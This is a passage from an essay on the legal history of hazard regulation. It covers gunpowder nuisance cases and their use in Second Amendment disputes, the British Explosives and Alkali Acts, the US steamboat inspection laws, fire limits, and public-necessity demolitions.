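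In *Heeg v. Licht* (1880), New York's highest court held that a gunpowder owner could be liable for an explosion even if he had not been negligent. Licht made fireworks and kept powder in a small brick magazine with double walls. One Sunday in September 1877 it exploded for no apparent reason and damaged Heeg's property, about 175 feet away by Heeg's account. The trial judge told the jury to find for Licht unless he had been negligent, and the state Supreme Court approved. Miller, writing for the highest court, reversed. He wrote that liability depended on "the locality, the quantity, and the surrounding circumstances", and not only on care. In his view, the fact that no amount of care could rule out an explosion showed how dangerous the magazine was. He read *Sands* as a decision about the form of an indictment, so although a prosecutor might have to allege negligence, an injured neighbour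 did not.

After 1880, gunpowder in New York could be a nuisance even if no one had been careless, but it was not always one. This seems the most sensible rule, because it takes account of both the chance of an explosion and the number of people nearby. But it gives an owner very little guidance in advance. In *Rudder v. Koopman & Gerdes* (1896), dynamite and powder had exploded in a wooden building in the town of Cullman, Alabama. The state's penal statute did not cover the facts alleged, so the Alabama Supreme Court, in an opinion by Head, had to go through the same cases again.

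The statutes removed this uncertainty. In *Sands*, two juries reached opposite verdicts on the same building, partly because the court had instructed them differently on the law. In *Foote*, the fire department had to prove only that the store contained powder. It could also act before an explosion, whereas the courts in *Myers* and *Heeg* decided who should pay after one. Cowen called the act one "to prevent a nuisance", but it forbade much that the judges in *Sands* would have allowed.

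Livingston would probably have accepted this. He preferred a statute to a jury of neighbours because he expected "artful men" to play on the neighbours' "imaginary fears". A fixed limit exposed a merchant with forty pounds to a penalty, but it also protected one with twenty from nervous neighbours. Legislators can be frightened too, but they have to set one limit for everyone.

### Do gunpowder laws justify gun laws?

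These old limits now matter in litigation over the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that individuals have this right and struck down a ban on handguns in Washington. Justice Breyer, dissenting, cited early gunpowder laws as evidence that the founding generation accepted restrictions for public safety. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that these were fire-safety laws and burdened self-defence far less than a handgun ban.

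The Court made history still more important in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). A government defending a gun law must now show that the law is consistent with the country's "historical tradition of firearm regulation". *The Myth of Continuity in American Gun Culture*, an article by a historian who has served as an expert witness for several states, explains the test. If a problem has existed since the eighteenth century and the founders did not regulate it, that counts against a modern law that does. If the problem or the technology is new, a state can point to an older law that is "relevantly similar" in how and why it burdened armed self-defence. *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) may have relaxed the test by directing judges to the principles behind the old laws.

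In 2022, Rhode Island banned gun magazines that hold more than ten rounds of ammunition. Owners had to modify them, sell them to a dealer, remove them from the state or hand them in, as the First Circuit explained in *Ocean State Tactical v. Rhode Island* (2024). The court, which hears federal appeals from the region, refused to block the law. According to The Public's Radio's *Federal appeals court rejects challenge to Rhode Island's ban on high-capacity magazines*, it compared the ban with restrictions on Bowie knives and sawed-off shotguns. It also cited eighteenth-century limits on how much gunpowder people could possess or keep in one container. Bearing Arms' *First Circuit Denies Injunction Request for Rhode Island Mag Ban* (2024), written from a gun-rights perspective, ridiculed the gunpowder comparison because towns had passed those limits to reduce the damage from fires.

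Another federal court raised the same objection when California cited gunpowder limits to defend its law against buying more than one gun a month. According to FindLaw, the old laws were meant to prevent accidental fires and explosions, while California's was meant to prevent crime. The court held California's law unconstitutional.

The text of New York's laws mostly supports the objectors. The legislature worried about powder in the wrong place, so it specified leather covers, tin canisters and seizures by firemen, but it did not limit how much powder a person could own. Even the 28 pounds a person could keep privately was enough for about 1,300 musket shots, at roughly 150 grains of powder each. A law that restricts where owners keep most of their powder burdens them much less than one that makes them give up a type of equipment.

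But the distinction between accident and crime is less clear than the California court made it. In *Myers*, Nelson thought the powder endangered the neighbourhood because an explosion "either by accident or design" would probably have killed people. Boston also applied its fire rules to guns. Massachusetts' *1783 Mass. Acts 218-219*, passed as an addition to the acts on storing gunpowder, set a £10 fine for keeping a loaded firearm in a house. Its purpose was to prevent fires, but it directly restricted how people could keep a weapon ready for use.

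The historian Saul Cornell draws a broader conclusion in *The Police Power and the Authority to Regulate Firearms in Early America* (2021), arguing that *Heller* ignored the founding generation's belief that the people had a right to regulate their own internal police. In his view, regulation was a way of preserving liberty, and the power to inspect, restrict and prohibit gunpowder was among the most far-reaching examples. But he overstates his evidence when he writes that Marshall singled out "firearms and ammunition" in *Brown v. Maryland*. The passage concerns the removal of gunpowder, and the two sides dispute whether a rule about gunpowder extends to guns.

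Cornell's argument works better as a reply to the claim that the founders considered arms and ammunition immune from preventive rules, since they plainly did not. The *Myth of Continuity* article adds that the founders had no limits on ammunition magazines because repeating guns were too rare and unreliable in the eighteenth century to cause a problem that needed a law. Gunpowder was common and obviously dangerous, and legislatures regulated it closely. This helps a state explain the lack of early magazine limits, but it cannot show that the founders would have approved of a ban.

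The First Circuit followed its Rhode Island decision in April 2025, in *Capen v. Campbell*, a challenge to the Massachusetts ban on assault weapons and large ammunition magazines. Snell & Wilmer's *First Circuit Upholds Denial of Preliminary Injunction Against Massachusetts Ban* (2025) notes that this ruling was also preliminary and that the court said further evidence or argument might change the result. At the start of 2026, courts disagreed about the gunpowder laws. The First Circuit had used them as one of several comparisons to support a limit on magazines, while the court in the California case had found them too different to support a limit on buying guns.

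## Licences and inspectors for explosives, chemical works and steamboats

A limit of 28 pounds suited shops that sold gunpowder, which stored it in much the same way. A single limit was little help with a gunpowder factory, where the danger depends on how far apart the buildings stand, how much powder each one holds and whether anyone brings in matches. From the 1830s, legislators in the United States and Britain began to require licences or certificates for dangerous works and machines, and to appoint inspectors to check them.

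A licence, like Shaw's fixed line, lets owners know in advance what they may do. But officials set the terms site by site, so the results depend heavily on who the officials are and how much they know.

### The Explosives Act of 1875

In October 1874 a barge carrying gunpowder and petroleum blew up on the Regent's Canal in London, killing the three men aboard. Major Vivian Majendie, an artillery officer who inspected gunpowder works for the Home Office, investigated the explosion. He had already investigated the 1871 disaster at a gun-cotton factory in Stowmarket, Suffolk. Parliament passed the Explosives Act in June 1875, and Majendie became the chief inspector under it.

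The *Explosives Act, 1875*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, covered gunpowder, nitroglycerine, dynamite, gun-cotton and every other substance made "with a view to produce a practical effect by explosion". This definition was broad enough to include new explosives that Parliament had never heard of.

Anyone who wanted to open a new gunpowder factory or a large magazine had to go through five steps:

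1. The owner drafted a licence and sent it to the Secretary of State with a scale plan. The draft gave the distances from other buildings, the construction of each building and protective mound, and the place for each process. It also stated the most powder and the most people that each building could hold at once.
2. The Secretary of State could reject the proposal or approve it, with or without changes. Approval only allowed the owner to ask the local authority to accept the site.
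3. The owner published a notice at least a month before a local hearing. Objectors could speak if they had given a week's notice of their reasons, but had to pay the costs of any objection that the authority considered frivolous.
4. The local authority could accept the site, refuse it or add conditions. An owner who disliked the decision could appeal to the Secretary of State, who could overrule the authority after considering its written reasons.
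5. The owner built the works. The licence took effect only when the Secretary of State was satisfied that they were sufficiently complete and matched the plan.

This order meant that neighbours debated a proposal that the government had already examined for safety. They could influence the conditions but not veto the proposal. The right of appeal partly addressed Justice Livingston's worry in *Sands* about frightened neighbours, but it also let a minister in London impose a magazine on a town that had refused it.

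Smaller dealers faced simpler rules, and fixed limits survived where premises were small and alike. A local authority had to license a store of up to two tons if its site, construction and contents met national rules. A shopkeeper could register for a fee of no more than a shilling, and could then keep fifty pounds in a house, a hundred if it was in a fireproof safe, or two hundred in a separate, purpose-built building. A private person could keep thirty pounds without registering.

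The Explosives Act also closed the loophole that London dealers had once used when they divided up their warehouses. It treated adjoining buildings with the same occupier as one place, and treated powder within twenty yards of a building, on its way in or out, as if it were inside.

Inside a factory or magazine, owners had to cover any iron or steel that might touch the powder, and keep out matches and grit by such means as searches, special shoes and working clothes without pockets. Making gunpowder at an unlicensed place carried a penalty of up to £100 a day.

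Owners of existing works got much gentler treatment. They had to apply for a certificate, but the Secretary of State had to grant it. If no earlier law or licence limited the powder in a magazine, the new limit was whatever the building could hold on 1 January 1875. Like Shaw's opinion in *Alger*, this protected people who had built lawfully, but it also let an old magazine hold more powder than an official might have allowed in a new one.

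### New explosives and outright bans

Chemists could make small quantities of gunpowder for experiments without a licence. A licensed manufacturer could also make a small batch of a new explosive for trial, as long as it was similar to the one in the licence and not for sale. The manufacturer had to notify the Secretary of State as soon as the explosive had been made. Anyone making explosives for sale needed permission in advance.

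Section 43 of the Explosives Act also let the Crown, by Order in Council, ban the manufacture, storage, import, transport or sale of any explosive so dangerous that "in the judgment of Her Majesty" public safety required it. In practice this meant the judgment of ministers, who did not have to wait for an accident or prove the danger to a court. They could also impose a lesser restriction, such as requiring a special licence. The one exception again favoured existing works, because an order could not absolutely prohibit anything an owner could lawfully do under a certificate for an old factory or magazine.

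This power went further than Shaw's argument, in which he assumed that a powder magazine would be safe enough somewhere. Parliament accepted that some explosives might be too dangerous to allow anywhere, and left ministers to identify them as they appeared. Ministers could therefore respond quickly to a new invention, but the section gave inventors no right to a hearing if they thought the ministers were wrong.

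Government inspectors enforced the act. They could enter a factory or magazine at any hour and take samples. If they found a dangerous practice that no rule covered, they could order the owner to correct it, though the owner could take the dispute to arbitration. Inspectors could not trade in explosives, hold a patent on one or have any other interest in the business.

The government gathered information from accidents. Owners had to report every fire or explosion at a factory or magazine, even one that hurt nobody, and needed permission to rebuild a magazine that an explosion had destroyed. After a death, a coroner generally had to adjourn the inquest unless a government representative was there to watch. The Secretary of State could order a public investigation and had to publish the report.

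### The Alkali Act and the 95 per cent rule

Explosives inspectors tried to prevent rare disasters, but alkali works did damage every day. These works made soda for glass, soap and textiles by the Leblanc process, which began by heating salt with sulphuric acid. This released hydrogen chloride, an acid gas. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* estimates that by the 1850s British works were releasing about 115,000 tons of it a year. The gas killed trees and crops, and landowners complained loudly.

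Suing was difficult because a landowner had to show which works had done the damage. *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* (Hawes, 1995) describes a Lancashire town that by the early 1860s had sixteen chemical works, six copper works and several dozen collieries and foundries. In January 1863 the county court there awarded a farmer £11 against a copper smelter for ruined crops. The judge thought a victim could recover the full loss from any one of the polluters, even if there were fifty. Higher courts later rejected this view, but Hawes argues that the threat of such lawsuits gave manufacturers a reason to cooperate with Parliament. In return, the manufacturers also wanted exemption from other nuisance legislation.

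A House of Lords committee under Lord Derby, whose estate bordered St Helens, took evidence in 1862. William Gossage, an alkali manufacturer, told it about a tower he had invented in 1836, in which water trickling down dissolved nearly all of the hydrogen chloride in the rising gas. The Alkali Act of 1863 therefore required every alkali works to condense at least 95 per cent of its hydrogen chloride. The manufacturers had agreed to this figure before Parliament adopted it.

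The chemist Robert Angus Smith and four sub-inspectors handled enforcement for the whole of Britain. Few works employed a trained chemist, and many proprietors followed their processes like recipes, so the inspectors often explained to owners how to run their plant.

A percentage was hard to check because an inspector had to know both how much gas the furnaces produced and how much escaped. In 1874 Parliament adopted a concentration limit of a fifth of a grain of acid per cubic foot of escaping air, which an inspector could check by sampling the flue. Neither rule capped total emissions, so pollution could still grow if the industry did.

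For other gases, the law required manufacturers to use the "best practicable means" of control. Hawes dates this requirement to the 1874 act, while the Environmental Chemistry Group dates it to the 1881 act. Smith and his deputy Alfred Fletcher argued that manufacturers should do the best they could with existing methods and adopt better ones when they appeared, rather than wait for a perfect solution. The standard could therefore become stricter without a new statute, but somebody had to decide what was practicable, and the manufacturers usually knew most about the costs.

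### The gas that the inspectors could not stop

Parliament required manufacturers to keep hydrogen chloride out of the air, and condensing the gas left the works with a great deal of liquid acid. Some works used it to make bleaching powder, but in St Helens much of it went into the Sankey Brook. There the acid reacted with drainage from huge heaps of sulphur-rich waste, left over from a later stage of the Leblanc process, and produced hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs. Hawes reports that people could smell it up to eight miles from the stream.

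The town's medical officer, Robert McNicoll, warned in 1873 that the gas was making people ill, especially infants. The council asked the manufacturers to stop dumping acid in the brook, but agreed that the ban would begin only when they had found an alternative that suited them. The manufacturers delayed until January 1877, when, with a Royal Commission investigating noxious vapours, they promised to stop. By 1880, tests showed that the acid in the brook had risen back to its old level.

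The inspectors dealt with the same firms in both cases, so the contrast helps explain why the 95 per cent rule worked. Gossage's tower was simple and cheap, and the acid it collected had some value. Methods of recovering sulphur from the waste existed by the 1870s, but they were expensive and unreliable. Smith was also asking firms to invest in them during a trade depression, when three of the oldest firms in St Helens had gone bankrupt. In 1890 only two local manufacturers were using the most practical method. By then the problem was shrinking, partly because a rival process was driving the Leblanc works out of business.

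Smith's critics thought he was too close to the manufacturers. *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation*, from the Environmental Chemistry Group, reports that he told the Royal Commission of 1876 he had brought only four prosecutions. His civil service colleagues were appalled, and after 1878 he had instructions to use the courts more. He remained reluctant because he believed manufacturers would accept advice more readily from someone who was not about to prosecute them.

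Four prosecutions in more than a decade could mean that Smith was lenient or that most works obeyed the rule. The second explanation is plausible for hydrogen chloride, because manufacturers could comply at little cost, but not for hydrogen sulphide, where they plainly failed to act. Even a tougher inspector would have had trouble there, because Parliament did not require works to keep acid and alkali waste apart until 1881, and it was very hard to prove who was responsible for the drainage from heaps that had been growing for decades. In 1882 Smith wrote to the manufacturers that sulphur recovery was "urgent" and threatened legal action when their replies did not satisfy him, but he died before he could follow it up.

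### Steamboats and the commerce power

In the United States, states normally made the rules for personal safety under their police power. Steamboats made this difficult because they crossed state lines. Alabama, Louisiana and Kentucky passed steamboat safety laws between 1826 and 1837. Federal courts refused to apply Louisiana's law to boats travelling beyond the state (Mashaw 2008), including one on a trip between New Orleans and Pittsburgh through the waters of ten states.

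Congress acted instead under its constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states, which the Supreme Court had held in 1824 to include navigation. A House committee in 1832 doubted whether this power allowed Congress to regulate how boats were built, but proposed a bill that did so. In *United States v. Jackson* (1841), the federal district court in New York upheld the power even over a ferry that never left the state. The steamboat acts were therefore not exercises of the police power, though they are evidence of how Americans regulated danger.

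Boilers were the main worry on steamboats. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about sixty people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study the causes. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law only in July 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150.

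The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boat's hull to be inspected every year and its boilers every six months. The owner or master applied to a federal district judge, who appointed one or more "skilled and competent" people to do the work. The owner paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection. The inspector certified an opinion on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the act did not define "sound" or require any particular test.

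Ten years later Edmund Burke, the federal Commissioner of Patents, collected complaints about the system, which Mashaw summarises. The judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people they appointed. Few people understood both hulls and boilers, so a captain with a bad boiler could choose an inspector who knew about hulls. Since boats travelled long distances, owners could also look for the most lenient inspector along the route, and the five-dollar fee gave inspectors a reason to be lenient.

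Precise rules are not much use if the people writing them don't understand the machine, and some of the law's more definite rules were mistakes. Congress told captains to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, to keep the pressure down, but in some conditions opening it by hand might have set off an explosion. Congress also required iron rods or chains instead of rope for steering, and had to drop this rule in 1843 because the rods and chains made boats hard to handle.

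### Boiler tests and licensed engineers

Congress passed a new steamboat law in August 1852 in response to another run of disasters. The encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths from seven boiler explosions in the preceding eight months. That total probably includes other accidents, since the best-known disaster that summer was a fire on the *Henry Clay*, which killed dozens of people in July when the boat was racing a rival down the Hudson.

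The U.S. Congress's amending act of 1852 replaced the inspector's general opinion with a test. Inspectors filled the boiler with water under pressure, which is safer than using steam because water stores little energy, so a failing boiler is more likely to leak than explode. A standard new high-pressure boiler, 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron, could operate at up to 110 pounds per square inch. It had to withstand 165 in the test, one and a half times as much. Weaker boilers got lower limits in the same proportion. Manufacturers had to stamp the iron with their name and its quality, and inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach.

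The act also dealt with a danger the 1838 law had handled badly. On most boats, the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. At the dock, the fires kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal weakened. Inspectors now had to make sure the boilers would have enough water "whether such vessel is in motion or not".

Engineers and pilots needed a new licence every year. Inspectors considered their knowledge, experience and "habits of life", and could revoke the licence for negligence. Each main port had one inspector for hulls and another for boilers. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw them, heard appeals and met at least once a year to make common rules. Inspectors who refused a certificate had to give written reasons, and those who issued one had to swear that it was true.

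Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi tried to measure the effect of both laws on the western rivers in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994). They combined lists of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crew had travelled. Averaging their yearly rates gives these figures:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 22.5 | 221 |
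| 1839–43 | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 2.2 | 42 |

Explosions fell by more than half after the 1838 act and by about 70 per cent after the 1852 act, but travel had already been getting safer since the 1820s, before any federal law. From a statistical analysis, Langlois and colleagues conclude that the 1838 act made no clear difference, while the 1852 act had a dramatic initial effect. They suggest that federal research may have mattered more than either act. Better water gauges and pumps that kept working when a boat stopped were coming into use around 1850.

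The timing suggests that the 1852 act deserves substantial credit for the drop in explosions. The figures imply about sixteen explosions in 1852 and five in 1853, and improvements that spread gradually from boat to boat would not normally cause such a sudden fall. But one year's numbers are small, and the law required some of the equipment that was already spreading, so nobody can neatly separate the law's effect from that of the gradual improvements. Mashaw has written that inspection "almost certainly" reduced accidents and deaths, though the Claremont Review of Books doubts this.

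### The *Sultana* and the act of 1871

In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis, killing well over a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. The boat was carrying more than 2,000 people, several times its legal capacity, and a mechanic had recently patched a leaking boiler instead of fully repairing it.

Stricter standards for new boilers would not have prevented this. The 1852 act already made owners liable for the fare plus ten dollars for each passenger above the number on the certificate, and it required inspectors to check boats between annual inspections. The *Sultana* already had a certificate when officers eager to send the soldiers home overloaded it, and no inspector stopped them.

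Until 1871 the steamboat inspection system had no single head. The supervising inspectors made rules together, and the Secretary of the Treasury could remove a negligent local inspector but could not make rules. That year Congress put a Supervising Inspector General in charge, under the Secretary, and extended licensing to captains and mates. Congress moved slowly, which commentators on recent AI bills have treated as a warning, but it also corrected particular faults as accidents and reports exposed them.

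### Real and nominal inspection

In 1840 a Senate committee complained that steamboat inspection was too often "nominal and formal". Much of the trouble arose because owners chose and paid the inspectors. In 1852 Congress gave inspectors fixed salaries, sent the fees to the Treasury and barred them from inspecting any boat in which they had an interest. An inspector who accepted any other payment lost the job and could go to prison.

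A salary removes one reason for inspectors to be lenient, but it doesn't give them a reason to be strict. In 1853, Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that the New York inspectors were not making owners comply with the new act. Smith was also salaried, and when he was lenient, it was because he wanted the manufacturers' cooperation and spent much of his time advising them. His advice probably helped more works meet the 95 per cent rule, so simply keeping inspectors and owners apart would not have solved the problem.

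Local control created a conflict of interest. For the first five years after St Helens became a borough in 1868, its mayor was an alkali manufacturer, and the industry supported about a sixth of the population. Smith wanted central inspectors partly because they would be free of such pressures. But Fletcher, the inspector responsible for St Helens, lived in Liverpool, and the council complained that works released gas at night when he was away. In the 1880s the government stationed an inspector named Ballard in the town. By 1885 the medical officer could report that the only known escapes of acid had been accidental.

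Instruments helped where inspectors could not always be present. Fletcher designed a sealed device that stayed in the flue and collected gas samples over several days, so owners could no longer comply only during an inspector's visit. The Treasury had to supply steamboat inspectors with uniform instruments for testing boilers. An inspector also needs less courage to refuse an owner when he can cite the pressure at which a boiler leaked instead of relying on his opinion.

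Inspectors also needed a penalty they could use in practice. Under the 1838 act, crew members whose negligence killed someone could be sentenced to up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, but Mashaw reports that juries would not convict men of manslaughter for simple carelessness. The government brought only eighteen prosecutions in the act's first decade. Nine ended in conviction, and six of those defendants had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Under the 1852 act, an inspector who found a weak boiler could refuse the certificate without a jury and before anyone had died. Unless the owner won an appeal, no other board could inspect the boat until the owner had fixed the fault.

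## Wooden buildings and houses destroyed to stop fires

A faulty boiler endangered the people on or near the boat, but a fire in one wooden house could burn down a town. To reduce this danger, towns set fire limits, districts in which nobody could put up a new wooden building. During a fire, they also let officials or neighbours pull down or blow up houses in its path. The loss fell on whoever happened to own a house next to the flames, and that owner often got no compensation.

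### Fire limits in Bangor

Wadleigh owned a wooden building in a district of Bangor, Maine, where the city had banned new ones. It was older than the ban and was lawful where it stood. Wadleigh then moved it to another lot in the same district, and a few days later the street commissioner and the city marshal took it down. Wadleigh sued them for trespass. According to the official report of *Wadleigh v. Gilman*, a jury put the damage at $154.07, subject to a ruling on whether the ordinance justified the officers' actions.

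In *Wadleigh v. Gilman* (1835), Chief Justice Weston of the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine held that Bangor could remove an unlawful wooden building as well as fine its owner. The city's charter let it pass laws needed for its "good order", and Weston thought no closely built city could be well ordered if it neglected the danger of fire. The charter capped fines at fifty dollars, so if a fine were the only remedy, an owner could pay it and leave a mass of combustible material in the middle of the city. Weston reasoned that the purpose of removal was to end the hazard, and that the owner had no right to complain of a loss that followed from an unlawful act.

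Wadleigh argued that moving a building is not erecting one. Weston replied that the danger came from the building's presence, however it got there. On Wadleigh's reading, owners could drag barns and stables into the centre of Bangor and turn them into shops.

Under the ruling, people who already owned wooden buildings in the district paid nothing as long as they left them in place. Weston wrote that interfering with those buildings would have exceeded the city's power, and he hoped that owners would replace them as land became more valuable. Anyone who built on a vacant lot had to pay for brick or stone. Weston thought these owners would benefit too, because the risk of fire worked like a tax on every building, insured or not. An owner who broke the rule lost the building and could also be fined. But Weston doubted that the city could charge that owner for the demolition, since the bill might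 exceed the maximum fine.

Because existing buildings were exempt, a wooden town stayed wooden for years. A later ordinance for the village of Houlton, quoted in *Inhabitants of Houlton v. Titcomb*, narrowed the exemption by forbidding owners to raise, roof or enlarge an existing building with wood. Officials needed a stronger reason to remove an old building. In *Swett v. Sprague* (1867), the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine considered a state act that let officials remove a burnt, dilapidated or dangerous building only after notifying the owner and deciding that the particular building was a nuisance or dangerous.

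Weston was not worried about abuse because, he wrote, voters chose the city government every year and a rule that the majority disliked would not survive. Elections protect the majority, but they did little for the Chinese laundry owners in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), whom San Francisco later refused permission to work in wooden buildings.

### London after the Great Fire

The fire of September 1666 destroyed 13,200 houses in London, according to the UK Parliament's *An Act for rebuilding the City of London*. Parliament passed new building rules the following February, and the city could rebuild under them without waiting for its old houses to wear out.

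*An Act for rebuilding the Citty of London*, available on British History Online, required outside walls of brick or stone. Builders could still use oak for door cases, window frames and parts of the shopfront. The act allowed only four types of house and matched three of them to the importance of the street. A house on a by-lane had two storeys besides the cellar and garret, and its front and back walls were two bricks thick at the bottom. A house on a principal street had four storeys and thicker walls. The city could appoint surveyors to check the work. A house that broke the rules was a common nuisance, and its builder had to give a bond to correct it or pull it down. A builder who refused went to jail, or the aldermen could have the house demolished.

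Owners rebuilt at their own expense, but Parliament tried to keep that expense down. Whoever built first put up the wall between two houses, and the neighbour had to repay half the cost, with interest at six per cent, before building against it. If brickmakers or workmen combined to demand unreasonable prices or wages, judges could set the rates. An owner who had not rebuilt within three years could receive a further nine months' notice. After that, the city could sell the land at a jury's valuation and give the owner the money.

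Nobody received compensation for having to build in brick, but the city had to pay owners when it took their land to widen a street. A jury set the price if the two sides could not agree. Owners whose houses gained value from the wider street could be made to contribute. A shilling duty on every chaldron or ton of coal brought into the port helped pay for the city's works. Parliament therefore treated building rules and land purchases differently in a single statute, nearly two centuries before Shaw explained the distinction in *Alger*.

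The rules at first covered only the City and its liberties, the adjoining areas under its control. *History of Building Regulations* reports that acts of 1707 and 1709 extended them to Westminster and banned timber cornices, and that an act of 1774 covered the whole built-up area. Parliament had to keep correcting the details, and in the preamble to the *Metropolitan Buildings Act 1772* it admitted that the existing acts had proved "insufficient" in many respects.

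### The right to pull down a house

In 1788, an American court used the Great Fire to show what happens when officials are afraid of being sued. It said the lord mayor would not order forty wooden houses pulled down because he feared being sued for trespass, and that half the city burned as a result. Cohan (2007) quotes the passage in *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*. The court blamed the mayor for a great deal, but his fear was understandable, since pulling down someone else's house is ordinarily a trespass.

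The common law already covered such cases under the doctrine of public necessity. In *Mouse's Case* (1608), a passenger on a ferry barge had thrown the plaintiff's casket overboard to stop the barge from sinking. Coke reported that this was lawful because the passengers would otherwise have drowned. The owners of the lost goods could recover from the ferryman if he had overloaded the barge, but each had to bear the loss if a storm had caused the danger and the ferryman was not at fault. Coke compared throwing the goods overboard to pulling down a house during a fire for the public good.

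The two situations are less alike than Coke suggested. The casket was helping to sink a barge full of people, whereas a fire might threaten only property, and a house in its path might survive if the wind changed. But Coke also stated the rule for houses in his report on the king's right to take saltpetre for gunpowder. To save a city or town, he wrote, "a house shall be plucked down, if the next be on fire."

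Shaw quoted this line in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Taylor v. Inhabitants of Plymouth* (1844). The town's firewards, the officials in charge at fires, had ordered a building pulled down, and its owners sued the town for its value. Shaw wrote that public safety justified pulling down a building when it was necessary, and that *salus populi* applied in such cases. If it was not necessary, the people who did it were liable.

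A Massachusetts statute, not the maxim, determined whether the town had to pay. It entitled the owner to compensation if the demolition stopped the fire or if the fire stopped before reaching the house. The plaintiffs' building was already burning in several places and was past saving when the order came. Shaw held that the fire had caused their loss, and they got nothing. Without a statute, they would have had no claim on the town. Maine's court repeated this in *Farmer v. City of Portland* (1873), noting that the common law justified the demolition but gave the owner no compensation.

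The defence has three main conditions:

- **Imminence.** A public disaster must be about to happen. During a fire in Macon, Georgia, in 1844, the mayor had a store blown up while its owners were removing their goods. They said that the flames were still about an hour away. The Georgia court ordered a new trial so that a jury could consider the value of the goods they might have saved.
- **Apparent necessity.** The person must reasonably believe that the destruction is needed, even if it turns out not to have been. In the English case *Cope v. Sharpe* (1912), which concerned the protection of private hunting rights, a gamekeeper burned a strip of heath to stop a fire that other men soon put out. The jury found that his fire had been unnecessary in the event but reasonable at the time, and the appeal court ruled in his favour.
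- **Good faith.** The purpose must be to stop the disaster. Someone who used a fire as an excuse to ruin a rival would have no defence.

Cohan explains that a private person can rely on the same defence, although acting alone is usually unreasonable once officials have taken charge. Anyone who acts must also take reasonable care to avoid needless damage.

### The goods in Surocco's store

On 24 December 1849, as a fire spread through San Francisco, John Geary had a house and store belonging to Pascal Surocco and others blown up with gunpowder. Geary was the town's alcalde, a chief magistrate much like a mayor under the Mexican system still in use there, and he acted on the advice of members of the town council. The owners were carrying out their goods at the time and could have saved most or all of them. They sued Geary personally for $65,000, and the trial court awarded them $7,500.

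In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), Chief Justice Murray of the Supreme Court of California held that someone who destroys a house in good faith and under apparent necessity, to stop a fire, is not personally liable. He reasoned that a house about to spread the fire to its neighbours becomes a nuisance that others may remove. Otherwise, "one stubborn person might involve a whole city in ruin" by protecting a house that was certain to burn anyway.

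The owners argued that this was a taking of private property for public use. Murray replied that the destruction benefited individuals or the city, not the state, so the constitutional right to compensation did not apply. The owners also asked who should judge whether the destruction was necessary. Murray left this to the person on the spot, because an owner's judgment "is clouded by interest" and by the hope of saving the property. A court could later find the destruction unnecessary and make that person pay.

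The fire reached the site within minutes, so the house was worth very little when Geary destroyed it. The goods still had value, because the owners would have carried them to safety. Murray answered that if officials had to wait for owners to empty their buildings, the demolition would often come too late. The necessity that justified destroying the house therefore covered the goods as well, and the owners could not recover their value.

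This is a good reason for letting Geary act at once, but it does not explain why the owners should bear the loss of goods that would otherwise have survived. Murray's treatment of necessity is also weak. He wrote that the evidence proved the demolition necessary because the house would have burned if left standing. That shows only that destroying the house caused little extra loss. Whether the demolition was necessary depends on its chance of stopping the fire, and the fire burned on past the gap. Geary could still have reasonably believed that it would work, which was all Murray's rule required. Murray seemed uneasy about the hardship the rule could cause and hoped the legislature would provide for compensation.

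### What New York's statute changed

New York already had such a law when fire destroyed hundreds of its buildings in December 1835. The mayor, Cornelius Lawrence, ordered others blown up, including warehouses full of goods. The statute allowed him and the aldermen to order the destruction of a building they considered hazardous. It required the city to compensate the building's owners but provided nothing for people whose goods were inside. Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *American Print Works v. Lawrence* that New York's courts refused to make the city pay for the goods, so several merchants sued Lawrence personally in New Jersey.

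Chief Justice Green ruled for Lawrence in 1847. He reasoned that the right to destroy a house in a fire belonged to individuals and existed before any government, so the statute had not created it. The statute had changed who judged whether the destruction was necessary. A private citizen who blew up a building still risked paying for it if a jury later decided it was unnecessary, but a jury could not reconsider the judgment of the mayor and aldermen. Justice Whitehead agreed, and doubted that any official would take on the job if he had to pay for a mistake on the evidence of bystanders "grown much wiser after" the event. He added that an official would still be liable for a wanton use of the power.

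New Jersey's Court of Errors, which heard appeals from Green's court, disagreed. Green summarised its decision when the case came back to him in the Supreme Court of New Jersey as *American Print Works v. Lawrence* (1850). The Court of Errors had held that the statute did confer a power, and that officials using it destroyed buildings for public use. It therefore considered the statute constitutional only because it provided compensation for the buildings. The court also held that the statute did not authorise anyone to destroy goods.

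This left Lawrence exposed to liability, so he changed his defence to say that there had been no time to remove the goods before blowing up the buildings. Green accepted this as a defence in October 1850, nearly fifteen years after the fire. Gunpowder can level a warehouse much faster than porters can empty it, but the appeal court had doubted that there could be time to destroy goods and not to remove them. It reasoned that the effort needed to destroy them would be enough to carry them out.

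Three years later, in *Surocco*, Murray treated the law of New York and New Jersey as settled and cited Green's 1847 opinion. He did not mention that the appeal court had since disagreed with Green about public use. The two decisions can be reconciled because Geary had acted without a statute, but the law on compensation was less settled than Murray suggested.

### Should everyone pay?

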